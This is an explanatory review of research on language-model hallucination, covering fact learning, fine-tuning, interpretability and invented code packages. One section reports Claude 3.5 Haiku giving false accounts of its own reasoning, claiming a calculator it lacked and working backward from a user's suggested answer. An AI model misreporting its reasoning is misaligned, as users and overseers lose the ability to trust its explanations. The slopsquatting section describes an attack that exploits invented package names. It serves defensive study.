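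Larger models also benefit from varied wording. *AFCS* (2026), which tests ways of rewriting documents for pretraining, found that a model with 7 billion parameters learned more from several question-and-answer versions of each fact than from one. Dropping half the facts to make room for more versions of the rest gave worse results.

### How many exposures a fact needs

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store, using facts about up to 20 million invented people. They counted knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one university out of 300 takes about 8 bits, and specifying all of a person's attributes takes about 47.

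A model stored about 2 bits per parameter when it was trained on each fact 1,000 times in varied wordings, and about 1 bit when it was trained on each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters could store facts about roughly five million people, so lack of capacity can't explain why a model of that size failed on 100,000. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

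These figures come from training text that contains only useful facts. When seven out of every eight tokens were junk, the model's capacity for facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, while its capacity for facts it had seen 1,000 times fell by a factor of only 1.3. This greater loss for rare facts may contribute to models' poor results on rarely used APIs. Putting a special token before each useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss for the rarer facts from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

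The timing of the exposures matters too. In an experiment described in *Facts in Stats* (2025), researchers inserted fictional facts into a model's pretraining text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure made a fact slightly more probable, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

### When confident errors begin

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model with 44 million parameters throughout its training on invented biographies. They tested it on wordings it had not seen for the person in question, and found that it learned in three phases:

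1. The model learns which answers are common in general, such as how often each birthplace occurs.
2. Its performance stops improving. It still cannot tell one person from another, and this plateau lasts almost proportionally longer when there are more people to learn.
3. It begins to connect individual names with their attributes.

During the plateau, the network appears to develop a way to pass information from the name to the place where the answer belongs. In current models, a component called attention does this by controlling how much each token draws on earlier ones. Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. It was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, although the model then took longer to learn about the rarer people.

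For most of the second phase, the model's predictions about people who were not in the training text are about as good as they can be. If 200 birthplaces are equally common, it gives each one a probability of about 1/200. In the third phase, just as it begins to learn facts about people in the training text, it starts giving high probabilities to wrong answers about people who were not in it.

A calibrated model would assign low probabilities to its guesses about people it had not learned about. In this experiment, the model's probabilities were a much weaker sign of its errors. It was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned about, so a system that decides when to abstain could use that difference.

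### Testing the singleton prediction

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate is the singleton share minus miscalibration. This suggests two ways to reduce hallucination, which are to have fewer facts that appear only once or to make the model less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025) tried both in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

Miao and Kearns started with a bigram model, a simple language model that predicts each item from the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 rows of film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and varied how often rows repeated. As the share of singletons (rows that appear only once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose with the share of singletons, which is why the theorem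 allows a false-row rate below that share.

They then left the share of singletons unchanged and made the model overconfident by counting some training rows twice. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 rows (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every row twice had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same.

The results were less consistent for neural networks. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, all older models with fewer than a billion parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference comes from the models' designs. GPT-2 is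 closer in design to today's chatbots, so 8–10% is probably a better estimate for them than 40%.

The hallucination rate in these experiments also differs from what most users care about, because the model chooses whose biographies to write and can lower this rate by sticking to people it has learned well. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy stayed about the same with repetition near the end of training but kept improving slowly with ordinary training. A programmer who asks about a particular function would gain little from a model that is more accurate only when it chooses the subject.

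### Teaching new facts to a trained model

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by people or other models, and those answers may contain facts the model doesn't know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others had suggested that training on such facts teaches a model to answer without any basis. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S, using real facts from Wikidata, a public database.

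In one experiment, researchers asked a model each question 170 times with varying prompts to find out which facts it knew. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions. The model always gave an answer, so every failure was a wrong answer.

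The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With such a training set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

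Accuracy fell much more when all the training examples were unknown. On test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, it dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training. Either stopping early or removing the unknown examples prevented most of the decline.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers it gave.

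### Bad habit or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning a habit of giving unsupported answers, partly because the damage spread to kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. Training on where places are, for example, could affect answers about who founded a company.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the basic result on three open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, but explained it differently. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers trained the model only on known facts, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause of the drop.

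To test whether new facts make a model forget old ones or teach it to answer without a basis, researchers invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million new facts about realistic names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while the codes never reduced it by more than 4 points. If the model were only learning to answer without a basis, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. Mixing pieces of code into the realistic names produced intermediate results, shown here for 10,000 new facts. The similarity score compares the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, with higher scores meaning they are more alike.

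| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two tokens replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one token replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old facts about similar names. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the same parameter changes also make it more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan. The experiment is strong evidence of interference between facts about places, but it covers only that type of fact. It doesn't show that interference also caused the spread to unrelated questions that Gekhman and colleagues observed.

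Other work suggests the interference may extend beyond similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Zucchet and colleagues saw their small model lose much of its old knowledge within the first few hundred steps of training on new people, before it had learned much about them. Adding biographies of the original people to the new training data helped only partly.

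The damage is avoidable, however. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in performance on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, the penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that teaching a model invented facts with carefully chosen training settings barely changed its accuracy on control questions about real people and things.

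### Experiments with code

Most models trained from scratch in these experiments were far smaller than commercial ones, and the facts they were taught were artificial, such as random birthdays. Names in a software library, by contrast, follow patterns and usually come with examples of their use, so experiments with real APIs better reflect the errors that programmers see.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes on 67 functions and other named parts of a version of the Python library cyclopts that was newer than the models' original training data. Before this training, the models ranked the correct name first among the options 14–19% of the time, close to the 10.6% expected by chance. Afterward they did so 29–38% of the time. When they had to write the code, models below 27 billion parameters still did no better than chance, though the researchers attribute this partly to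 the models' trouble following the test's instructions. New facts again displaced old ones, as the two smaller models got worse at Python's standard library. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy there fell from 25.0% to 17.9%.

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on some new functions helps it use others. They collected functions that Python libraries had added or changed since the end of 2023 and wrote programming tasks that required them. They kept the tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, failed in all three attempts without documentation. They then fine-tuned the model on tasks for about 80% of the functions and tested it on 348 tasks for the remaining functions.

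| Training | Solved without documentation | Solved with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT, a method that trains models to use retrieved documents | 1.7% | 85.3% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at using documentation but taught it almost none of the missing facts about other functions. Because Liu and colleagues had already removed the tasks that the original model could solve by guessing, the low scores without documentation do not show that naming patterns are useless. On the harder tasks that remain, practice with hundreds of other new functions rarely lets a model work out the right call.

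## What happens inside a model that does not know

The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained was less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned about. If larger models contain a similar difference, it might help explain why they sometimes admit ignorance and sometimes invent an answer. Researchers look for it by studying the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing its reply.

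### How researchers read a model's activity

For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates in a series of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number and use it to adjust the hidden state. Looking at neurons one at a time reveals little, because most respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

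Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that match something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "unfamiliar name". A common tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions. It approximates each hidden state *x* as a weighted sum:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here *d<sub>j</sub>* is the direction for feature *j*, *a<sub>j</sub>* is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes both poor reconstructions and the number of active features, so most of the *a<sub>j</sub>* are zero for any given token. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

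A label shows only that a feature tends to accompany something. To find out whether the feature is a cause, researchers use steering. They add or subtract a multiple of *d<sub>j</sub>* in the hidden state while the model runs and see whether the output changes. For example, if an "unfamiliar name" feature helps to cause refusals, strengthening it should make the model refuse questions about famous people.

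Attribution graphs show how features influence one another on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features that roughly reproduce what the neurons do, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path in the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step contributes to the answer.

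The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model drew on one part of a prompt more than another.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each feature in a sparse autoencoder was active on known and unknown names.

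Some features separated the two groups in all four categories. One "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and its "known" counterpart was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers. The researchers also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were active more often on these, as expected.

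They then asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss.

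Certain attention components normally carry facts from a name to the place where the answer belongs. These components attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and steering a known name with the "unknown" feature reduced attention to that name. The feature therefore seems to affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it refuses to answer.

The autoencoders in this experiment were trained on the pretrained model, but their features also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the distinction between known and unknown names, and that post-training connects it to saying "I don't know".

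Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They also steered strongly, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Steering this strong can show that a feature is able to change the answer, but it is weak evidence of how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

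Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

In the graph for the apology, features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant fed into a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball".

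Steering mostly supported this account. When the "known answer" features were switched on, the model named seemingly random sports for Batkin, including chess. When they were suppressed, it sometimes answered the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". It is a famous paper, but Karpathy was not one of its authors. The error seems to arise as follows:

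1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name activates several of the "known name" and "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model does not refuse.
4. Having started an answer, the model needs a title. It associates Karpathy with deep learning and supplies a well-known paper from that field.

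To test the second and third steps, the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features. The "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model refused to answer. The researchers also tried the reverse. The model normally declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, but it invented one when they switched the "known answer" features on. The fourth step is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the answer and did not trace it the same way.

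This account may help explain fake references, which are hard to explain with the singleton theorem. An author or topic can be familiar enough to suppress a refusal even if the model has not reliably stored which papers belong to it. Similarly, recognizing the name of a library as familiar as pandas might suppress "can't answer" for `pandas.read_jsonl`, whether or not that function exists. This is a hypothesis that Lindsey and colleagues did not test. An invented package should leave the default refusal in place, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied confidently about a made-up JavaScript package, so this protection does not always work, at least in other models.

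Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the other effects required raising feature activity far above its natural level. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Explanations that differ from the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorized addition table for single digits, in which 6 plus 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, they gave the correct answer, 95.

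The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the graph showed that the model had used a different one. The researchers suggest that the model learns to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and it develops its own way of adding because training favors whatever produces correct sums.

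The model also used this internal method outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A detail that looks recalled from memory can therefore come from a calculation that the model may not be able to describe.

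A model's explanation can be clear and describe a valid method, yet be false as an account of what the model did. A programmer can still check whether the method would work, but can't rely on the explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

Two other cases involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. In the first, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one. In the second, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backward from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Changing the suggested answer consistently changed the reasoning to match.

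By contrast, the model did compute the square root of 0.64, and misleading suggestions did not change its final answer. In these examples, the written reasoning was misleading only for the problem the model could not solve. However, a few hand-picked cases from one model cannot show how common this is.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons linked to hallucination. They asked six open models general-knowledge questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words that gave the answer, then trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible. The classifier typically needed less than 0.1% of a model's neurons.

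The table shows how accurately the classifiers detected hallucinations in new answers. The figures in brackets are for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General knowledge | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
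| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The chosen neurons did better in all but one case. The classifiers also worked on the pretrained versions of the models, so the signal exists before post-training.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. But they found that simply turning the neurons down was not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

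Later work casts doubt on how special these neurons are. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and a medical version of it. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection held up to varying degrees in Gemma 3, with scores of 0.81 on general knowledge, 0.97 on biomedicine and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

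However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier tends to pick one of them more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the search on resampled data gave only partly overlapping sets, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three types of question. The signal seems to be spread across many neurons, which would also explain why randomly chosen neurons often did better than chance in the earlier study.

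The evidence that the neurons cause hallucination is weaker still. Switching them off in Gemma 3 lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Removing a cause of errors would be expected to raise accuracy. The drop may reflect extra refusals, which the scoring counts as wrong, or slight general damage to the model. Cavus and colleagues did not test the models' other abilities, so they cannot rule out general damage.

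*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six subjects. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on the others. Those trained on code reached only 0.585 when tested on code. But the code task was to spot security flaws, and other tasks involved moral judgments or the sentiment of financial news. A wrong answer to such a question need not be an invented fact, so the poor transfer may partly reflect different kinds of error.

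### Signals that code is wrong

Whether a model recognizes a name only roughly predicts whether a particular answer is right. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues also found a more specific feature, whose activity just before an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

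Code allows a stricter test because researchers can run it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B and recorded its hidden state at the end of each prompt, before it had written anything. From this state alone, a simple classifier predicted whether the model's first program would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, but prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.66. The classifier still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states.

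The signal could still be largely an estimate of difficulty, because the problems ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco controlled only for length. A tool could use such an estimate to decide when to ask for human review, but the estimate would not show that the model had detected a specific gap in its knowledge.

Other studies examine the hidden states after the model has written the code. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a 2025 paper by Ribeiro and a partly different team. The task was to sum the odd values at even positions in a list. One model wrote a program that went through the odd positions instead. A signal from the model's hidden states ranked the correct program above this one, but the model's token probabilities and stated confidence did not.

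In the 2026 study, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how reliable this signal is in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One test was to pick the correct program out of four for tasks that use libraries such as pandas, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When they extracted the signal from other tasks in the same benchmark, the best method succeeded 71–77% of the time. When they used examples from a different benchmark, the same method's success rate for Mistral-7B fell from 73.5% to 36.3%. Another method reached 60%, but which method worked best varied with the model and the benchmark.

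The researchers suspected that the signal was picking up differences in style between correct and incorrect programs, so they made pairs of programs that differed only in a small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. On the library tasks, a signal extracted from these pairs was good at identifying the correct program in similar pairs, but this did not carry over to choosing among programs that models had written.

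In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.90 on programming problems in the best setting, though performance generally dropped on real software projects. Klassert also tried to locate errors within a program. When the program was known to be wrong, the three lines ranked most suspect included the fault 81% of the time in the best setting. Locating errors was much harder when correct and incorrect programs were mixed together.

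These code studies count any program that fails its tests as wrong, so they do not distinguish invented functions from faulty logic. Their methods also require access to the model's hidden states, which a programmer can get from an open model but usually not from a commercial one. The provider of a commercial model would have to build the check into its service.

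## Tests of invented packages, functions and versions

Researchers count invented names separately from faulty logic by giving a model many programming requests, extracting the names of packages and functions from its code, and looking them up in a registry or in the library. They don't have to run the code, so a single study can cover hundreds of thousands of programs.

### From a line of code to a package name

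Extracting the names is harder than looking them up. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of the image library OpenCV, which Python programmers install with `pip install opencv-python` but load with `import cv2`. The install command uses the package's name on PyPI, while the import statement uses the name of a module, a unit of code inside the package. The two names are often the same but don't have to be, so a test that looks up every imported name in the registry can count correct code as an invention.

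*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of invented packages, ignored import statements for this reason. The researchers took some package names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. To get the rest, they asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. The answer to the second question had to begin with a package name even if the task needed no package, which may have encouraged the models to make some up.

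Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, checked both import statements and install commands. Early versions of the paper counted some correct imports as inventions. The November 2026 version matches imports to real packages using a published table of about 1,157 module names, which was the largest correction for every model. This and other corrections, such as no longer counting packages that already existed when the model named them, lowered each model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. The table does not cover less common modules, so the corrected rates probably still count some valid code as invented.

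### Invented packages in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript. About half of the requests were programmers' questions from Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 code samples led to 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were not in the package registries.

The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the 13 open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.6% for Python and 4.0% for JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26% and 36%. For some models, the rate depended on how the researchers obtained the names. When CodeLlama 7B wrote Python install commands, it invented 16% of the packages, well below its overall rate.

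To see whether the same names came back, Spracklen and colleagues picked 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Random sampling could explain the names that never came back, but not those that came back every time.

The researchers also checked several possible sources of the invented Python names:

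- Deleted packages explained almost none of them. Only 0.17% had existed on PyPI between 2020 and 2022.
- Confusion between languages explained some, as 8.7% were real JavaScript packages.
- Simple misspellings were uncommon. Only 13% of the names were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half differed from the closest one by six or more.

All 16 models invented more packages when a request was about a topic or package that had become popular within the past year. This fits the theory and the training experiments, which predict more errors on facts that are rare in the training text.

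Models could often recognize package names they had invented. When the researchers asked four models whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, three were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. A model can therefore write a name that it would reject if asked directly.

### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November, Churilov checked each suspicious name against the live registries, using two methods per registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Packages that someone registered after the model named them still counted as invented.

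| Model | Reasoning setting | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no extended thinking | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no extended thinking | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | default | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | default | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | minimal | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

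GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by the rate of invented packages per mention but first by the rate per response. It returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests, and responses without code lower the per-response rate because they cannot contain an invented package.

None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, and three ran with little or no extended reasoning. The study therefore shows how often ordinary assistants of early 2026 invented packages, but it can't show how often the best current models do, especially when they can reason at length or search a package registry.

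The rates are close to the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. However, Churilov took the names from the code, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models, so similar percentages do not prove that the rates have stayed the same. The requests had also been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data, which would lower their rates.

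The large gap between open and commercial models is gone in the new results, but they include only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2. It has 671 billion parameters, far more than the open models in the earlier study, most of which had 34 billion or fewer. Small open models may still have high rates.

An invented package name can look ordinary. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to set up monitoring for a program and wrote code that loads two packages: `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which exists, and `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not.

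All five models invented the same 104 names. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all invented mentions, by the paper's count. More than half of the 104 were one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and posts that refer to packages by informal names, or that they extended the same naming conventions too far. Either would produce the same error in models from different companies.

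### Slopsquatting

An invented package usually causes an error when someone tries to install it, but PyPI and npm let almost anyone register an unused name. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. A developer who trusts a model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code. Names that a model repeats are more useful to an attacker than one-off errors, and if several models invent the same name, the attacker can reach users of all of them.

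Checking whether a package exists no longer catches an invented name once an attacker has registered it. The check also has to cover whether the package is trustworthy, for example based on its age and how widely people use it.

About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study (about 1%) had been registered. At least one of these packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Some of the registrations may have been harmless or protective, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had hosted malware before the registries removed them.

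Churilov's list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public for about six months, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others. These rates are nearly equal, but with so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

### Requests that name something fictional

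In the studies described so far, any invented name came from the model, but a user can also supply one, perhaps from a faulty memory or another chatbot's answer. Dasu and colleagues wrote impossible requests, some of which refer to a fictional package or function as if it were real. The table shows how often the models went along with the request instead of pointing out the problem.

| Fictional item in the request | All 17 models | Five largest models |
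|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI module (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Each row is based on 6 to 20 requests, so small differences between rows are unreliable. The gap between npm and Java is large, but the study does not explain it. One possible reason is that npm has about 4.2 million packages, so a model has little basis for ruling out a plausible name, while the standard parts of Java are far fewer and better documented.

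Larger models were much better at recognizing requests that were impossible in principle, such as writing a program that would violate a mathematical theorem. The smallest models wrote ungrounded answers to 84% of these requests, and the larger models to 32%. For fictional npm and Rust packages, the rate fell only from 100% to 85%. Models can learn theorems from many textbooks but have no text from which to learn that a particular package was never published.

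Models usually detected visible flaws, and were misled by only 14% of requests that misspelled the name of a real package. They gave ungrounded answers more often to requests framed as examples for internal documentation (64%) than to those framed as questions from a learner (43%). But each request appeared in only one framing, so the requests themselves may explain part of the difference.

Churilov's 3.6–5.0% is the rate at which a model introduces a fictional package by itself, and the 94% from Dasu and colleagues is the rate at which it accepts one from the user, so the two results do not conflict. DeepSeek-V3.2 was in both studies. In Churilov's, 4.8% of the packages it named in response to ordinary requests were invented. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, it went along with all 22 requests for fictional npm and Rust packages but did not hallucinate on any of the solvable requests.

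Raj and Sahu found the same contrast in a single test of coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages at rates of 0–10% on routine tasks and 40–73% on requests designed to provoke the error.

The risk in everyday use therefore depends on how often users mention things that do not exist. Suppose 1% of requests name a fictional package and a model accepts it 94% of the time, while 3% of its responses to other requests contain an invention. The overall rate would be 0.01 × 94% + 0.99 × 3%, or about 3.9%. If 10% of requests named a fictional package, the rate would be about 12%. Neither study measured how often users mention things that do not exist. Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their acceptance rates may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

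### A doubtful rate for Rust

Packages in the programming language Rust are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 programming tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. They extracted 48,494 crate names from the models' code and found that 22.2% were not on their list of real crates. The rate ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus.

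These figures are probably much too high. About 45% of the names counted as invented were real modules, most often `thread`, which belongs to Rust's standard library. Zheng and colleagues attribute these to the model mistaking a module for a crate. However, a Rust program can correctly import the module with `use std::thread;` and then call `thread::spawn` to start a new thread. The extraction method treats the word before the double colon as a crate name, so it could count this code as an error.

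Other entries look like text-processing errors. The ten most common "crates" include `tu32`, `trefcell` and `thashset`. Without the initial *t*, these are `u32`, `RefCell` and `HashSet`, all standard types in Rust. Programmers often write a tab as `\t`, so the extra letter may come from a tab that the extraction program misread.

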